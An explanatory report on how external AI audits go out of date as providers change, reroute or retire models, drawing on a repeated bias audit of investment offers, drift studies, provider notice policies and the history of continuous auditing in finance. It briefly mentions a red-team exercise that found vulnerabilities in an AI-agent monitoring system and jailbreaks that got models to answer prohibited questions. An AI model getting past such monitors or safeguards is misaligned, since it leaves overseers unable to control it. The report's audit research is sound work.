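# Designing External AI Audits That Stay Valid as Models Change

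## What an external AI audit is and why its results go out of date

In an external AI audit, an independent party assesses an AI system, or the company that makes or uses it, against stated criteria. The audit is meant to give people who cannot look inside the company, such as a hospital choosing a chatbot or an insurer writing a policy, findings they can rely on. Other industries have long used similar checks. Accountants audit company books, and independent laboratories test the batteries in vacuum cleaners before they go on sale. Miles Brundage, who founded an institute to promote AI audits, made the vacuum cleaner comparison in an interview with Kahn (2026), published as *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*.

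External auditing of AI is new. In September 2026, the field had no agreed standard for a rigorous audit, according to Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* Even so, an Illinois law, SB 315, requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, 2026). Six companies have also agreed with the White House to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026 (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, 2026).

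An audit takes weeks or months, and its report describes the system that the auditor tested. Developers keep changing their systems in the meantime, so by the time the report is published, it may describe a version that customers can no longer use.

### Audits, evaluations and monitoring

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as a systematic, evidence-based process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims. The auditor aims to provide assurance, a favourable conclusion that others may rely on with a stated degree of confidence. An audit can also end in an adverse finding that the system fails a criterion or that the evidence contradicts one of the company's claims.

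An evaluation is narrower than an audit and can be any activity that measures or describes a property of a model, a system or an organisation. A team that asks a model 500 chemistry questions and publishes the score has carried out an evaluation. The score becomes audit evidence when an auditor compares it with a criterion, checks that the tested model is the one customers use, and takes responsibility for a conclusion.

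Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, take three conditions for an audit from aircraft certification. The auditors must be independent and external, follow a systematic, traceable process under some standard, and test at the level at which the requirement applies, so that a claim about a whole system needs a test of the whole system. Much of what is called AI auditing does not meet these conditions. Davis and colleagues reviewed 58 documents on audits of how AI components work together, and nearly two thirds of them proposed a method without applying an existing one. Auditors are also often only partly independent. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that in many early "external" assessments the developer chose the assessor, paid for the work and set its scope, and could sometimes veto the publication of bad results.

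A company's internal audit team does similar work from inside. It can catch faults before release and check compliance with the rules, but *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) points out that outsiders do not regard it as independent, and Brundage and colleagues agree that it cannot provide credible assurance on its own. AI companies' published safety policies give such teams little role. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored those policies on their internal audit commitments. Microsoft scored highest, at 50%, and Google DeepMind and xAI scored 10% each.

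Continuous monitoring is the company's own running watch on its systems, through error counts, blocked requests, user complaints and automatic tests. An auditor may check whether the monitoring works but does not own it. If the outside party itself collects and judges evidence at short intervals, or after each relevant change, that is continuous auditing. (Brundage and colleagues use "continuous monitoring" for both.)

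### One audit from start to finish

Suppose a developer claims that its chat assistant will not help users break into computer systems, and hires an auditor to check. The two sides first sign a contract that fixes the scope. The scope might include the public chat product with its default settings and safety filters (separate programs that block certain requests and answers), but exclude a special version for security firms. The auditor then sets the criteria. For example, the assistant might pass if skilled testers obtain working attack code in fewer than one attempt in a thousand. Brundage and colleagues recommend writing down the questions, measures and threshold before anyone knows the results, so that nobody can change them afterwards. They also want the auditor to be free to widen the scope if something unexpected turns up.

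The auditor then gathers evidence by attacking the assistant, reading policies and incident reports, interviewing staff, and confirming that the version under test matches the one in public use. The lightest audits take a few weeks, and more thorough ones take months. Charnock and colleagues describe a real example of a lighter audit, in which one employee of METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, spent three weeks in March 2026 attacking part of the system that the developer Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. The employee found several previously unknown vulnerabilities.

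The company now receives a draft. It can correct factual errors, supply evidence the auditor missed and respond to the preliminary conclusions. Brundage and colleagues propose keeping these responses on record and sending unresolved disputes to arbitration so that they don't delay the report. Charnock and colleagues propose giving the company a limited right to redact sensitive details, while the auditor keeps editorial control and tells readers whether the redacted passages matter to the conclusions.

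The final report sets out what the audit covered and excluded, the auditor's conclusions and confidence in them, the reasoning, and recommendations. The developer's board gets the full text, but the public may get only a summary. In Charnock and colleagues' scheme, the developer then publishes its own report on which recommendations it will adopt and how.

Most of the testing happens early in this sequence, and publication comes last. If drafting, reply and redaction take six weeks, even the newest test result in the report is six weeks old when it is published.

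### What the auditor can see, and what a model's name refers to

An auditor with black-box access can only send inputs to a model and read the outputs, for example by submitting a thousand requests for attack code and counting the refusals. White-box access also includes the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine how it behaves), architecture and training data. With it, an auditor could, for instance, retrain a copy of the model to stop refusing and then test how much harm it can do. Brundage and colleagues found that most outside evaluators get only black-box access, through an API, the interface that customers' programs use to send requests to a model.

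A model identifier is the name users enter to call a model, and the model it refers to can change. In *Where can I check the model alias updates?*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a user noted that the name "gpt-4o" pointed to a version dated 6 August 2024 and asked when that had started. The dated version is a snapshot, a fixed copy that lets anyone with access repeat a test. Researchers want snapshots for much the same reason auditors do. In *Feature Request*, another post on the forum, researchers asked for a dated version of GPT-5 whose behaviour would not change after they had published results on it.

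Some model names are designed to refer to different models over time. OpenAI's "chat-latest" refers to whatever model ChatGPT currently offers to paying users, and OpenAI's *Changelog* lists updates to it on 24 June, 6 August and 7 October 2026. An auditor who tested "chat-latest" in September and again in late October would have tested two different models. This is an example of product drift, in which the provider replaces, redirects or retires the model behind an identifier.

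In version drift, the provider keeps the same model under the same name but changes how it serves that model. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September 2026. Three days later it fixed a fault in how both models received images, without renaming them, and advised customers who used images to rerun their evaluations.

### What changes, and how fast

Brundage and colleagues warn that a company can change the risk considerably without altering the model itself, by relaxing a filter, connecting a new tool or sending some users' requests to a different model at certain times of day. They sort the things an audit examines by how quickly each one changes. The table follows their order and adds a rough pace for each.

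| What can change | Rough pace | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Default settings, standing instructions and safety filters | Days to weeks | The company lowers the threshold at which a filter blocks a request |
| Surrounding software | Days to weeks | An update deletes part of the conversation that the model needs |
| Users' behaviour | Days to weeks, often gradually | Users pass around a new way of getting past a filter |
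| Model weights behind a given name | Weeks to months | OpenAI points "chat-latest" to a new model |
| Company procedures, safety culture and security | Months to years | The company changes who must approve a release |

The criteria used in an audit can also change. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that the company revised its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, on 18 August 2026. An auditor who had assessed a model against the July text would have had to check whether the conclusions still held under the new one.

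Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* gives an unusually full account of changes to the company's programming assistant, which belong at the fast end of the table. On 4 March 2026 Anthropic lowered the assistant's default "reasoning effort", which governs how long the model thinks before it answers, and restored it 34 days later after complaints. On 26 March it shipped a change that was meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions left idle for over an hour. A bug cleared it again at every turn, which made the assistant forgetful, and the fix took 15 days. On 16 April Anthropic added an instruction to keep answers short, found that this hurt the quality of the code, and withdrew it after four days.

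An auditor who tested Claude Code for three weeks from 10 March would have tested it with the lower setting throughout and with the bug during the last few days. If the auditor had published at the end of April, Anthropic would already have reversed both, and the report would have accurately described the March product but not the one on sale. An auditor working only through the API would have noticed nothing, because none of the three changes affected the API. Users were complaining in early March, but even Anthropic's internal tests did not at first reproduce the problems they described.

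A company's procedures change more slowly than its models, and Brundage and colleagues think an in-depth review of procedures once or twice a year is enough. A finding about how a company makes release decisions can therefore stay valid through several new models.

### Auditing a developer and auditing a buyer

A developer trains its model and chooses the filters and settings around it. The developer can tell the auditor what changed and when, keep a snapshot for as long as the auditor needs one, and open the model for white-box tests. It can also repair faults the auditor finds in the model.

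Many companies that use AI buy it from a provider. A bank that builds an assistant on a provider's model controls its own instructions, its data and the staff who check the answers, but the provider decides when to change or withdraw the model. In *Clarification needed*, also from OpenAI's forum, a business that ran its product on a dated snapshot of GPT-5 mini had been notified that the snapshot would shut down on 10 December 2026, but could not tell from the notice whether the general name "gpt-5-mini" would go on working. The amount of notice varies. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page shows that the company gave six months' notice for a group of older audio models, announcing on 20 July 2026 that it would remove them on 20 January 2027. Davis and colleagues cite Belo, an Argentine financial start-up that lost access to Anthropic's Claude without warning. The loss disrupted more than 60 accounts,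 and the firm's only recourse was an online form.

The buyer may still have to answer for failures in a component it can't inspect or keep from changing. Davis and colleagues add that it remains unclear how far a company can modify a bought model before it takes on its own legal obligations under the EU's AI Act. Brundage and colleagues exclude buyers from their scheme and argue that an audit of a buyer is fully credible only if someone has also audited the underlying model.

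That standard is hard to meet, but an audit that falls short of it can still be useful. An auditor can check whether the buyer uses a dated snapshot or a model name that the provider can point to a newer version, who reads the provider's notices, what tests the buyer runs before switching models, and what it does if a model is withdrawn without warning. These findings concern the buyer's conduct, so they should stay valid longer than a score for whichever model it uses that month.

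### Two ways an old result misleads

People can keep relying on a favourable audit result after it has stopped being true, even if nobody has lied. For example, a developer might change a chatbot's filters after an audit in March, and a hospital might then buy the chatbot in October based on the March report.

The opposite mistake is to dismiss a bad result because a newer version exists. If an auditor finds that an assistant provides attack code, the company may reply that the finding concerns an old version that customers no longer use. The existence of a newer version doesn't show whether the finding still applies. Sometimes it doesn't apply, as a report on 24 September that GPT-6 Sol handled images badly would have been out of date a day later. But the old and new versions may share the source of the fault. On the day it released Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic also introduced an instruction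 to keep answers short. In one of the company's evaluations, this instruction lowered the results of both Opus 4.7 and its predecessor by 3%, so moving to the new model would not have fixed the problem.

An expiry date is the obvious remedy, and it works for favourable results if the period is short enough. When the six months are up, the hospital can no longer cite the report, so the developer has a reason to invite the auditor back to regain its good result.

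A company has the opposite incentive when a finding is adverse. The finding lapses on the same date whether or not anyone has repaired the fault, so the company has no reason to pay for a new test and some reason to dispute the draft for as long as possible. Tying validity to the model version is worse, because the company can then end the finding by releasing a new model, which it was probably going to do anyway. Brundage and colleagues propose that audit findings should lapse automatically once the assumptions behind them, such as the model version, no longer hold. They state this rule for findings in general, although most of their examples are favourable, since they expect companies to have the chance to fix problems before publication. Taken literally, the rule would end an adverse finding when the model version changed, even if the fault remained.

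Keeping adverse findings in force forever would also be unfair, because a company that fixed the problem would gain nothing by doing so. But favourable and adverse results should not expire on the same schedule. Anyone who relies on a favourable result is trusting the system as it is today, so they need recent evidence. An adverse result records a failure that happened, and setting it aside requires evidence of a repair, which a later date or a new version number does not provide.

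## How quickly audit results stop describing the model in use

New York City requires employers that use AI tools in hiring to commission an independent bias audit, and the result counts as evidence for up to a year. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) tested whether a result can stay accurate that long when the tool runs on a language model bought from a provider. Facchini ran the same audit on 14 September 2025, on 14 September 2026 and five weeks after that, making 248,400 calls in total to models from five providers. Only one of the four models in the first audit was still available under the same name and through the same channel a year later.

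### An audit repeated over 13 months

In each call, Facchini told the model that it was an experienced venture capitalist, gave it a short pitch for an AI language-learning tool, and asked whether it would invest and, if so, how many euros. Only the founder's name and university varied. Each of the 36 names signalled a gender and one of six origins (White American, French, Han Chinese, Latinx, Kurdish or Roma). Half the founders had studied at Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua, and the other half at the University of Utah, the University of Sussex or the Harbin Institute of Technology. Combining the names with the universities gave 216 founders, and Facchini submitted each one 25 times, so one run of one model took 5,400 calls.

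The first audit covered OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Mistral Large 2411. By September 2026, Google and Mistral had retired their models, and Together AI, which hosted the DeepSeek model, had withdrawn it from the service Facchini used. Only GPT-4.1 was still available, as gpt-4.1-2025-04-14. Facchini retested it alongside Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and newer models from OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and Mistral. In October, six models judged the original pitch again, along with five new pitches for businesses such as a bookkeeping tool and a marketplace for children's clothes.

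Founders from elite universities received more money in all 16 runs on the original pitch. In October, this premium also held in 33 of the 36 combinations of model and pitch after a correction for the number of tests. All three exceptions involved GPT-5.6 Sol. Facchini examines how long a measurement of the premium remains accurate and does not call the premium unfair, since an elite degree might be useful information for an investor.

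### The same name a year later

Facchini reports the premium as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual values spread. By convention, a d of 0.2 is a small effect. In September 2025, GPT-4.1 offered elite graduates €16,950 more on average, and its offers had a standard deviation of about €36,000, so d was 0.47. A year later, the gap was €12,966 and d was 0.37.

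Other effects also changed between 2025 and 2026. GPT-4.1 gave founders with French names more than those with White American names in 2025 (d = 0.30), but not in 2026. The penalties for having studied in China or Britain instead of the United States shrank by 60% and 79%. Facchini tested nine effects jointly (education, gender, five comparisons of origin and two of university country) and found p = 0.005. If nothing had changed, differences this large would turn up about once in 200 tries. The prompts were byte-for-byte identical, so they cannot explain the change.

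The evidence for any single effect is much weaker. A model may treat one particular name oddly, so 5,400 calls with only 36 names are weaker evidence about names in general than 5,400 independent observations would be. Facchini therefore also ran tests that count each name, rather than each call, as one observation. After correction for nine tests, no effect is statistically significant. The correction raises the p-value for the elite premium from 0.084 to 0.585, and the one for French names from 0.015 to 0.131. An auditor who counted calls would have reported a significant fall in the elite premium.

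One problem is that the study was too small for this stricter test. Even before the correction, 36 names were enough to reliably detect a change in the elite premium only if d moved by 0.18 or more, and it moved by 0.10. A further test rules out a change of 0.20 or more in the elite premium, but not in the French premium.

Facchini's software also did not log which model answered in the first wave, in September 2025. Billing records support the identity of the Google, Mistral and DeepSeek models, but OpenAI's usage history no longer covered that period, so the only evidence for GPT-4.1 is the code that made the requests. Facchini distinguishes a change in how a provider serves a model (version drift) from the use of another model under the same name (product drift), but the answers cannot show which happened at OpenAI. Facchini interprets the result as version drift but does not claim to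 have identified the cause.

### Five weeks of ordinary variation

The October repeats help show how much a model's results move anyway. The table gives the elite premium for the five models whose names did not change between the two dates. The last column counts names and corrects for nine tests per model.

| Model | d, 14 September 2026 | d, 18 October 2026 | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
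| GPT-4.1 | 0.37 | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| Mistral Large 2512 | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.21 |
| DeepSeek-V4 Pro | 0.77 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.009 |

This result for GPT-4.1 hardly changed in five weeks, so its shift over the year looks more like a real change. The same comparison weakens some of the other results. GPT-4.1's premium for female founders changed as much in five weeks as it had in a year, and its results for Latinx names changed by about the same amount over both periods.

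Claude Fable 5.1's behavior changed clearly within five weeks. During the October run, the first fifth of the calls took 48 minutes and the remaining four fifths took 18. The amounts the model offered had also become more varied. Facchini's code and settings had not changed. Anthropic may have changed something, but one repeat cannot show whether the shift would have lasted or reversed the next day.

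GPT-5.6 Sol's premium fell by half, but it had also risen from 0.27 to 0.42 between the first and second halves of a single run in September. Facchini reads this as instability in the model. An auditor therefore has to know a model's normal range before calling a difference drift, because a shift of 0.10 that is worth investigating in GPT-4.1 means little in GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Other changes behind an unchanged name

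In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) tracked many more models for a shorter time. For more than four months, they sent the letter "x" every hour to 189 endpoints (an endpoint is one model served by one company) and recorded the probability the model assigned to each possible start to its answer. A sudden, lasting shift in those probabilities suggests that the company has changed the model or the hardware and software that run it.

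They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. If changes arrived at random at that rate, nearly 60% of endpoints would change at least once in a year. The rate differed greatly between companies. Endpoints at the hosting company Fireworks changed an average of 2.2 times a year, while the 19 OpenAI endpoints did not change. Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models, which anyone can download and many companies host.

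The OpenAI result is a reason to be cautious about Facchini's finding on GPT-4.1, but doesn't refute it. Chauvin and colleagues observed those endpoints for a combined 6.9 years, and at a true rate of 0.4 changes a year, they would still have had about a 6% chance of seeing none. They also counted only large shifts, and they finished in December 2025, early in Facchini's year. Of the four companies they asked about suspected changes, two did not reply and two declined to give details, though one of those two, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly.

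Chat products can change faster than APIs. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) followed Claude Sonnet 5 in its chat interface for about a month. The model usually said its training data ended in January 2026, but on six days in September it said the end of August. On those days its comments were 16% longer, it scored proposed reforms lower, and it gave presidential actions a score of zero about twice as often. Models are unreliable about their own training dates, but the writing and judgments changed on the same days, which suggests that Anthropic was serving a different model or configuration. An audit run only on those days would have described something that most users in September never saw.

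A change in the chat product can leave the API untouched, as Anthropic's changes to Claude Code did. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) tested how far xAI's Grok 4 would endorse ethnonationalist pseudo-science. In October 2025, the web version gave scores from 10 to 92. Two weeks later, all its scores were between 70 and 75, although xAI had documented no new version. The average score through the API was 24.8 both times.

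The largest reversal comes from SpiralBench, a test of how chatbots respond to users with delusional ideas in long conversations. Its creators tested GPT-5 through the API in August 2025 and found about ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful behaviour. When *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) repeated the test in October, the ratio had flipped. Different teams ran the tests, which could explain some of the difference, but GPT-4o scored about the same both times. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) notes that OpenAI can redirect the tested model name to updated versions. It also notes that neither this comparison nor the other drift studies it reviews give the smallest change they could have detected.

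Two further studies come from outside auditing. *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) tested GPT models for 18 months on the same task, predicting a material's bandgap, which determines how it conducts electricity. One model's error jumped within a day in November 2024, after OpenAI changed an endpoint. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) measured answer length in 40 supposedly frozen models and found it stable in only 8. This is weak evidence that the models themselves changed, because some of the steepest falls in length were in small open-weight models, and changes in what people asked may explain part of the trend.

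### When a newer model takes over

Facchini also compared each of the four original models with the one its provider offered in September 2026. Differences in behavior matter to an auditor because the new model takes over the old one's work, and a buyer may assume that the old audit still applies.

The nine effects, taken together, differed in all four pairs, and most between DeepSeek's models. The 2025 model funded elite graduates 7 percentage points more often than other founders and, among funded founders, gave them €30,435 more. With its successor, the gap in amounts fell to €9,403, but the gap in funding rates grew to 33 points. A regulator that had set a limit on the gap in amounts would have seen the bias shrink by more than two thirds, even though elite graduates' chances of getting any money had risen from about 62% to 91% and other founders' only from about 56% to 57%.

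Whether the gap grew between the two Mistral models depends on the measure. Cohen's d more than doubled, from 0.23 to 0.51, but the gap in euros fell from €24,084 to €19,691. Cohen's d rose because it divides the gap by the standard deviation, and the new model's offers varied much less.

Three of these comparisons also span a year, so they mix the effect of the new model with anything else that changed in that time. Only the OpenAI models answered on the same day. Their overall patterns clearly differed, but the difference in the elite premium alone is not statistically significant after correction. DeepSeek's is the only change in the elite premium that remains significant after correcting for all 36 tests.

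The best-known study of drift also compares successive versions. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) gave the same tasks to OpenAI's March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Some later papers cite the study as evidence of change in the same model, but Chauvin and colleagues note that OpenAI had openly labelled the snapshots as different versions. The changes it found are therefore closer to product drift.

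*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* is best known for reporting that GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51% between the March and June 2023 versions. The first version of the paper tested only primes. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a reply to that version, added composite numbers and found that the March model nearly always guessed "prime" and the June model nearly always guessed "composite". The model's behaviour had changed, but there was no evidence that it had lost an ability.

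The 84% and 51% come from a later version of the paper, which used 500 primes and 500 composites. Someone could score about 84% on that mixture by calling a number composite if it ends in an even digit or a 5, and prime otherwise. The March result therefore still does not show that GPT-4 could test whether a number is prime.

The safety results are more relevant to an auditor. Chen and colleagues wrote 100 questions that the models were not supposed to answer directly. GPT-4 answered 21% of them in March and 5% in June. When the researchers added a jailbreak, a text designed to get around refusals, it answered 78% in March and 31% in June. GPT-3.5 became slightly less safe on the plain questions, answering 2% in March and 8% in June, and it answered nearly all of them under the jailbreak in both months.

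Chen and colleagues also measured how much answers vary when the model stays the same. On an opinion survey, 27% of GPT-3.5's answers changed between the March and June versions, compared with 2.8% between two runs of the March version and 7.0% between two runs of the June version. Average scores can hide such changes. GPT-4's accuracy on a US medical licensing exam fell by only about four points, but 12.2% of its answers changed, as the new version corrected some old errors and made new ones.

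### How much notice providers give

An auditor could plan around these changes if providers announced them early enough. Facchini examined 43 passages from the public documents and contracts of the five providers and Together AI, as they stood on 29 October 2026. One person classified the passages with help from a language model, so there is no second person's classification to compare.

| Company | Minimum notice it states | What happened to models in the study |
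|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months; 3 for specialised variants; about 2 weeks for previews | GPT-4.1: 3 months |
| Mistral | 6 months; 1 for models not in general release | Mistral Large 2411: 3 months |
| Anthropic | 60 days | Claude Fable 5.1: still available |
| Together AI | 2 to 3 weeks; 3 days for redirects | DeepSeek-V3.1: withdrawn, length of notice unknown |
| Google | None for stable models; 2 weeks for previews | Gemini 2.0 Flash: about 3.5 months; Gemini 3.7 Flash: redirected |

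Facchini could compare promised and actual notice for two models, GPT-4.1 and Mistral Large 2411, and both companies gave half of what they had promised. OpenAI's policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but the company gave no reason for the shorter notice for GPT-4.1, which it will shut down on 14 January 2027. Two cases are too few to establish a pattern. OpenAI's list shows the full six months for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, but three months for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

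Even a full six months is shorter than the year for which New York accepts an audit, and some models do not last that long. Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August 2026. Eight weeks later, on 8 October, it began sending requests for that model to Gemini 3.8 Flash and announced the redirect in its changelog the same day. An audit that began on release day and took six weeks would have been valid for two weeks after it was finished. Requests that use the old name still work without an error message, and Facchini found that the model's response does not mention the replacement, so a customer who doesn't read the changelog may not notice the change.

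Contracts offer little protection against model changes. No contract Facchini read guarantees that a particular model will stay the same or that the provider will announce changes. Google's terms let it discontinue an API at any time, and OpenAI's terms let customers leave if OpenAI substantially reduces a service. The notice periods appear in documentation that the provider can edit. Large customers may have negotiated better terms privately.

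These periods apply to retirement, and providers promise much less about changes in how they serve a model. Anthropic keeps the weights fixed for each model name but says it may change the request router, the safety classifiers and how the model selects words, and that these changes occasionally have minor effects on behaviour. On 1 July 2026, after an interruption, it brought back Claude Fable 5 with the same weights and a new safety filter. OpenAI says it changes its infrastructure a few times a year and that this can alter a model's output. Providers usually publish dates for replacements, but Facchini found no document giving the date of a serving change to GPT-4.1 during the study.

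### How a bias can outlast the evidence for it

Facchini explains these results with a theory called evidence anchoring. The theory classifies audit findings by whether the property belongs to one model or to a whole class of models, and by whether the organisation accountable for the system also controls changes to the model. A company that runs an open-weight model on its own servers decides when the model changes, so it knows when an audit result has stopped applying, while a company that buys access through an API usually doesn't know.

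When a provider replaces a model, an audit of the old one goes out of date even if the bias it found remains. Models from different providers learn from similar data, including records of investors favouring elite graduates, so a successor is likely to favour them too. But the auditor measured one model on one date, so the reported figure describes a model that is no longer available. The buyer must then defend its system with outdated evidence, and nothing in the audit report or the model's answers shows when the model changed.

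Facchini names findings that would count against the theory: that the bias disappears in successor models, that successors show exactly the same effects as their predecessors (so the old audit remains valid), or that providers are required to announce changes in advance.

None of these turned up, but the theory has not passed a demanding test. Facchini developed it after collecting the first two waves of data, and both the year-long GPT-4.1 comparison and the comparisons with successors come from those waves. The prediction about different pitches preceded the October calls, but it held in 33 of 36 cases, and the hypothesis required all 36.

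How long an audit result stays accurate also depends on the property audited. Facchini wanted a bias that was large and present in every model, because a small one would have been hard to track, so its survival is weak evidence of how often other properties survive. GPT-5's behaviour towards delusional users reversed in two months, and GPT-4 became much harder to jailbreak between March and June 2023. Providers work to remove such weaknesses, but they may have no particular reason to stop a model from favouring Harvard graduates. Facchini recommends auditing whole families of models, which would work only for properties that the successors share.

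## What continuous auditing has achieved in finance and information security

Accountants faced a similar timing problem in the 1980s. Companies were moving their records from paper to computers that processed transactions all day, while auditors still tested a sample of those transactions months later. Some auditors responded with software that repeated their tests every day. Nearly four decades later, companies can clearly run such checks, but there is little evidence that the checks change how managers behave. Most of the research also concerns internal auditors, who work for the company they audit, so the results may not apply to external auditors.

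### Two early systems

In *Continuous Auditing of Database Applications*, Groomer and Murthy (1989) proposed putting the auditor's tests inside the accounting software. Their "embedded audit modules" are sections of code that capture information for the auditor as the program runs. A module in a payments program might, for example, copy every payment above a set amount to a file that only the auditor can open. They showed how to build such modules in a commercial database and gave the auditor an interface for searching the results.

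AT&T Bell Laboratories was developing its own system at the same time. Its records include a paper on the system, *Continuous Process Audit System*, dated October 1989. Vasarhelyi and Halper (1991) gave a fuller account in *The Continuous Audit of Online Systems*. They built the system for internal auditors who had to check large, paperless systems. Vasarhelyi (1996) recalls in *CPAS/CCM experiences* that the project began after a survey of an internal audit department identified the company's large computer systems as a major risk.

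At first, the Bell system took copies of the reports that the audited software already produced, sent them to a separate workstation and extracted the figures, without adding any code to that software. Vasarhelyi planned to add embedded modules later, but warned that they could slow a large system. The team tried the prototype on two very large financial systems. The first was still changing rapidly, so they started with basic tests and added more as the auditors used them.

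Demand for continuous auditing grew after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which required managers of US-listed companies to report on their controls over financial reporting. Treasury & Risk's *Raising Red Flags* (2008) describes many companies, including Siemens, installing monitoring software in response.

### How a transaction is tested, flagged and followed up

Vasarhelyi uses long-distance telephone billing as an example. Call records arrive on tapes from independent telephone companies. The billing system sorts the records, posts them to customers' accounts, prices each call, applies special tariffs and prints the bills. The auditor chooses something to count at each stage, first tapes, then call-minutes, dollars and printed bills. The auditor decides in advance how the count at one stage should relate to the count at the next, and how much variation is normal. If ten million call-minutes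 leave one stage and only nine million reach the next, the system has probably lost some calls.

Some of these relationships are equations. For example, the amount billed should equal the value of the invoices received, minus the value of those that failed a check, adjusted for any change in the value held back. Suppose invoices worth $1,000,000 arrive on Monday, $20,000 worth fail a check, and the value held back rises by $5,000. The system should bill $975,000. If it bills $940,000, the software reports a gap of $35,000 and compares it with a threshold that the auditor has set, allowing for the season.

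Vasarhelyi found that a system needs several levels of alarm. Minor alarms report faults in the audit software itself. Low-level operational alarms go to the managers who run the process, more serious ones go to the auditor and start a special audit, and the most serious also go to top management.

A rule can also test one transaction at a time. *Continuous Auditing and Monitoring* (2025), a guide from the Institute of Internal Auditors, suggests flagging any company-card payment that exceeds the holder's limit or goes to a prohibited merchant. The auditor then checks whether the flagged payment is a real error, since the test may have misread the data, and looks for the cause. Management draws up a plan with a named owner and a completion date.

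The plan should also name an indicator that the auditor can measure before and after the repair. Under the guide, management can report a plan as resolved once it has completed the promised actions, so a company can close a finding before later monitoring shows whether the repair worked.

Continuous audits usually run tests periodically rather than every second. The IIA suggests looking for duplicate invoices daily, checking payroll every pay period and reviewing card payments monthly. The right interval depends on the risk, the pace of the business process, the time needed to set up the test and how closely managers already watch the process.

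Auditors can test settings as well as transactions. They record baseline settings, such as the approval limits in a payment system, then check whether anyone has changed them and whether that person had permission. The IIA notes that computer controls often deteriorate before errors appear in the data, so a changed setting can be an early warning.

### Evidence from companies and experiments

The best-known field pilot took place in the US internal IT audit department at Siemens. In *Continuous Monitoring of Business Process Controls*, Alles, Brennan and colleagues (2006) describe building a separate system that could read data from the company's business software but not change it. They concluded that people greatly underestimate how much of an auditor's procedure and judgement can be turned into formal rules. They also had to redesign parts of the existing audit programme, because many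 of its steps mixed work that software could do with work that needed a person.

These conclusions are about how to build a system and do not show that it found errors sooner than the old audits. In principle it should find them sooner, because a daily test can catch a duplicate payment the next day, while an annual one may take a year. But it will do so only if a rule covers the error and someone acts on the alarm.

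Survey results on the adoption of continuous auditing are mixed. *Putting Continuous Auditing Theory into Practice* (2008) cites a 2006 survey by the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers, in which half of the responding firms used some form of continuous auditing and most of the others planned to start soon. Compact's *Continuous Auditing & Continuous Monitoring* (2013) reported that adoption was still low in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. These results do not show that use declined, because the surveys covered different firms and "some form" of continuous auditing could mean a single automated test.

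Researchers have mostly used experiments to study how continuous auditing affects behaviour. Gonzalez (2012), in *When is Computerized Continuous Auditing Less Effective at Deterring Fraud?*, ran two experiments in which participants had repeated chances to gain by cheating. Continuous auditing reduced participants' sense that they could get away with fraud more than periodic auditing did when the odds of detection were high, but less when the odds were low. A plausible explanation is that someone who repeatedly cheats under constant auditing and is never caught soon learns that the audit is weak.

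These perceptions did not lead to a corresponding difference in how often people cheated. Gonzalez suggests that the experiment's neutral wording, which avoided terms such as "fraud", may have made cheating too easy to justify. That may be right, but the experiments provide no evidence that continuous auditing reduced fraud.

Barr-Pulliam (2019), in *The effect of continuous auditing and role duality*, studied 188 practising internal auditors with an average of 12 years' experience. Each read about a division head who could earn a bonus by manipulating the division's earnings. The cases differed in whether auditing was continuous or periodic, and in whether the internal audit team kept its auditing separate from its advice to managers.

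The auditors thought manipulation least likely when auditing was continuous and the team kept the two roles separate. They were also more likely to say they would report manipulation if the roles were separate. Continuous auditing made no overall difference to reporting, but it did increase reporting of manipulation in which managers change real business activities, such as by delaying spending, and not just the accounts. The experiment measured what internal auditors expected managers to do and what the auditors said they would do themselves, but did not observe managers.

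In *The Effects of Continuous Auditing and COVID-19*, Eulerich, López Kasper and Sofla asked 125 sales professionals, whose work is subject to audit, how likely they were to comply with company controls. Conscientiousness affected compliance more in a crisis than in normal times, but its effect did not depend on whether auditing was continuous.

An earlier, more favourable study is no longer usable because its journal retracted it in 2015. *Potential Functional and Dysfunctional Effects of Continuous Monitoring* (Hunton, Mauldin and Wheeler, 2008) reported an experiment in which 72 managers manipulated earnings less under more frequent monitoring. The American Accounting Association retracted 25 articles after an investigation found a pattern of misconduct by Hunton, according to Accounting Today's *American Accounting Association Retracts Articles By Professor Accused of Misconduct*. The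 association found no evidence that Hunton's co-authors knew of the misconduct. Retraction Watch, which tracks withdrawn research, reports that a 2010 paper on continuous monitoring was also retracted, so readers who find either study cited in an older review should discount it.

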